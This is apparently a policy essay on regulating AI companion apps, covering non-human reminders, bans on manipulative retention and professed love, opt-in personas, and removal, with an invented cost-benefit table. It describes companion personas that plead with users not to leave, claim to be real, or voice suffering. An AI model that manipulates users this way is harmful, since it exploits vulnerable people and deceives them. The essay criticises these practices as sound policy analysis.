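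None of this answers van der Rijt and colleagues' complaint about self-respect, which applies to users who know exactly what they are talking to.

### Do reminders help attached users?

Legislators who require regular reminders that a companion isn't human hope the reminders will make users less attached. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged this idea in a February 2026 opinion paper. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, since attached users usually already know their companion isn't human.

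The two researchers also think reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond it was supposed to weaken. It could also make a lonely person feel lonelier by pointing out that her only confidant isn't a person. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a user might want to die to join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in a final message.

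The argument about distress is more convincing than the one about confiding. Denise has known about Martin for two years, and a hundredth notice would hardly give her a new reason to trust him. But users seem to find the subject painful. The people interviewed for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) often alternated between treating the AI as a partner and as "just a machine", and they felt doubt and sadness along with their attachment. Some of them evidently remind themselves. The suicide risk is serious but impossible to estimate from one message, and the opinion paper draws on related research, not on a trial of reminders. Its authors call for research on reminders, including when a chatbot should pause them.

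Session length may also be the wrong trigger for restrictions. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' dependence on chatbots was correlated with how often they used them, while legislators have focused on how long each session lasts. A three-hour session timer would miss someone who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes each time.

A reminder about the time, such as "It's one in the morning, and you planned to stop at seven," is different because Owen may have lost track of the time, and the reminder holds him to his own plan. A company could offer this as a setting. A government that still wanted compulsory reminders about what a persona is could first test them on some users and compare the results.

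A defender who appeals to dignity might say that repetition can change an attitude even if it adds no information, as when churchgoers recite a creed they already know. But churchgoers chose to attend. A state that repeats a message to Denise over breakfast is trying to improve her attitude to herself, which Kant thought nobody could do by force.

### Begging, and who asked for it

A ban on manipulative retention is the easiest restriction to defend. It is suitable because companies can comply, as the wellbeing app Flourish showed by never manipulating users who said goodbye. A warning would be milder but probably less effective, since Owen already knows what Tess is doing. The ban also does well in the balancing step because it takes away very little that users want.

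An appeal to dignity can help a regulator restrict the hooks a persona uses to keep users talking without overruling anyone, since users are likely to agree with it. To restrict hooks as harmful, the regulator has to show damage, and most hooks take only a minute or two of a user's time. The attempt alone is enough to justify a restriction on grounds of dignity, because it treats the user as a source of income whether or not he gives in.

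Some users ask for clingy characters. Someone writing a gothic romance may want a vampire who hates goodbyes, and a total ban would spoil the story. The rule could instead allow clinginess within the story but require the app to drop the character whenever a user wants to log off, cancel or delete. This would also help Owen, because the rule would bind the company no matter who wrote Tess.

### "I love you"

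A ban on professed feelings is where the choice of aim matters most.

If the aim is to prevent harm, the ban is only weakly suitable, because nobody has tested its effect in isolation. There is more reason to worry about narrower claims by chatbots. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about Character.AI, describes a user whose chatbot claimed to be "real". The claim made the user want it to be true, so knowing that it wasn't was upsetting. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* advises against expressions of vulnerability, fear or suffering, because they lead people to make sacrifices for a companion. It suggests that a companion could say "I don't experience distress when offline" instead.

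These proposals are milder than a ban on all professed feelings. A government could forbid a persona to claim that it is human or that it suffers when the user leaves, except in a story the user has set up. Martin could still say that he loves her. The broader ban fails the necessity test until someone tries this narrower rule and finds that it doesn't work.

If the aim is to protect dignity, the necessity test does little to limit a ban, because a government that defines the wrong as the sentence itself can always show that it needs to ban the sentence. Judges should therefore be strict at the first step and demand an argument that the declaration degrades Denise. If they accept one, a German court that took inviolability literally would end its analysis there, while a court that balances would still have to ask whether the affront is serious enough to outweigh her interest in her private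 life.

### Plainer defaults

Governments could also keep humanlike personas legal but change the default. In *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Evan Selinger argues that AI systems should have only the humanlike features they need to do their job. Developers who wanted to add more would have to show that the additions were beneficial and not unduly risky. One of ChatGPT's voices, Juniper, said "Of course we are!" when asked whether it and the user were friends, but Selinger thinks ChatGPT doesn't need to be anyone's friend.

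Selinger expects readers to object that people cope well with fiction. He replies that a film has clear boundaries and an ending, and that a play like Hamlet doesn't adapt to individual members of the audience. A chatbot adapts to its user, never has to end and may serve hidden corporate motives, so it is harder to consent to. This is a good argument for telling people about those motives, but it is less persuasive in the case of Denise, who has had two years to find out what Martin is like.

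Plainer defaults might even be popular. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured humanlike tone in more than 400,000 examples from data on how people use and rate language models. Users tended to prefer the less humanlike text. Users considered phrases such as "happy to help" wordy and "I can imagine that feeling" potentially misleading. The researchers also made a model sound less human without worsening its performance.

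However, most of the people Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed wanted more humanlike AI. Both findings may be right, since people may want a livelier partner after a chat about food than when they need a spreadsheet formula. The wish for humanlike AI also grew with a country's cultural distance from the United States. People in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated the same chatbot as more humanlike than people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States did (4.0 compared with 3.3 out of 5). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore oppose blanket restrictions, although their short experiments can't show what is safe over two years.

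An opt-in system would deal with most of these differences. The assistant would be plain until an adult asked for a persona. Before first talking to Martin, Denise would read what the company stores, how it tries to keep customers and what happens to Martin if the company closes. This is a milder alternative to a ban for a government that wants to prevent manipulation or harm. It would not resolve a government's concern about objective dignity, though it would at least keep personas from declaring love to people who only wanted help with their taxes.

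The obvious weakness of opt-in is that people click "accept" without reading, and a company can keep asking until they do. Owen would also have opted in to Tess. Separate choices for each feature would help him more than a single button, because he could have her affection without her unprompted messages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends letting users decide what a chatbot remembers and not imposing one model of the relationship on everyone. Adults have an even stronger claim than teenagers to make these choices.

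### Companions designed to let go

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* goes further and proposes a healthier companion. This companion would express pleasure when its user saw friends, gently disagree with her now and then, and be able to join conversations with several people. It might also grow more independent over time or bring the relationship to a natural end. This last idea is based on the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Some versions grew up under a child's care, found a partner and moved away.

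The paper presents these as hypotheses, and nobody has tested most of them. The proposed endings also fit poorly with its advice on honesty. A companion that says it "wants" a dignified retirement is professing a desire it may not have, just as Martin does when he professes love. Someone also has to decide when the story ends, and Denise would be unlikely to welcome the company's decision to have Martin marry a vet and move to Suffolk.

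These designs could be very useful as options, especially for people who would like to stop but feel guilty about it. But requiring them by law would interfere with a user's relationship much more than a ban on begging does.

### Removing companions altogether

The best new evidence for removal is a trial in France of 12,365 adults by CESifo, a research network based in Munich, reported in Fortune (2026). Half had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the others went about their normal lives. The people who chatted enjoyed the conversations but reported feeling lonelier. This trial was far larger than the British one and is less reassuring. But it compared chatting with not chatting, so it is as much evidence against confiding in a plain assistant as against Martin.

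Some users would also lose a great deal from removal. The Replika users in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) felt closer to their companion than to most other people and things in their lives, even their close human friends. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes a sanction that was meant to protect children but harmed chatbot users who were themselves vulnerable to a crisis. Removal can't be justified as necessary to prevent harm while so many milder measures remain untried.

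If the aim is to protect dignity, a government has to claim that the relationship itself is degrading, not just some of the things Martin says. It would then struggle to explain why it removed companion apps but not ChatGPT, since most Americans who use AI for company use ChatGPT.

A company or government that removes companions anyway can at least give notice. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how to design safer endings, notes that human relationships tend to break down gradually, while companies change companions suddenly and without asking users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companies publish a closure plan on the day they launch. The plan could include file formats that other services can read, insurance to keep the servers running for a while, or a promise to release the code or hand the service to a steward. Denise might want to know who would become the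 steward and inherit two years of her private conversations.

Notice makes a removal less cruel, which counts in its favour in the balancing step. It doesn't make the removal necessary.

### A million invented users

In a hypothetical example of balancing, an app has a million adult users, and 30,000 of them (3%) are seriously dependent. A government is choosing between removing the app's companions and banning manipulative retention tactics.

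Suppose removal helps half of the dependent users and leaves a tenth worse off, because they grieve badly or move to a worse app. The rest find another companion and carry on as before. Among the 970,000 other users, 24% miss their companion a lot, the same share as in Elon University's survey. Suppose the ban on manipulative retention helps a fifth of the dependent users, and 10,000 others lose some pleading they enjoyed.

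| Invented result | Removal | Ban on manipulative retention |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users helped | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Dependent users made worse off | 3,000 | 0 |
| Other users deprived of a companion they miss a lot | 232,800 | 0 |
| Other users deprived of something minor | 737,200 | 10,000 |

Removal helps a net 12,000 dependent users, 6,000 more than the ban on manipulative retention. To help those extra 6,000, the government takes away a companion that 232,800 others would miss greatly, or about 39 people for each extra person helped. That could still be worthwhile if serious dependence ruined lives and the others recovered within a week, but the government would need good evidence of both.

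The answer also depends heavily on how many users are seriously dependent. If 30% were, and the other assumptions stayed the same, only about three people would lose a companion they would miss a lot for each extra person removal helped. Many people would accept that trade, and governments accept worse ones when they restrict dangerous drugs.

### What the numbers leave out

Someone who believes in objective dignity would say the table counts the wrong things. If Martin degrades Denise, she should be counted among the people whom removal protects, however much she misses him. So should everyone else in the same kind of relationship with a companion, perhaps nearly all of the million.

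Someone who understands dignity as autonomy has a different objection. The 737,200 people who lose "something minor" may not care much about their companions, but the government has still overruled each of them on a decision about their private life. Some philosophers would add that Owen's need for help doesn't weaken Denise's claim to decide for herself, and that nobody should simply subtract one from the other.

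Adding more people to the table would not settle whether a restriction is justified, because one side would count a million people degraded by their AI companions and the other a million overruled by their government.

The table also leaves out what the company did. Testing Tess's pleas on its loneliest customers would show contempt for them even if the pleas failed and no users were dependent.
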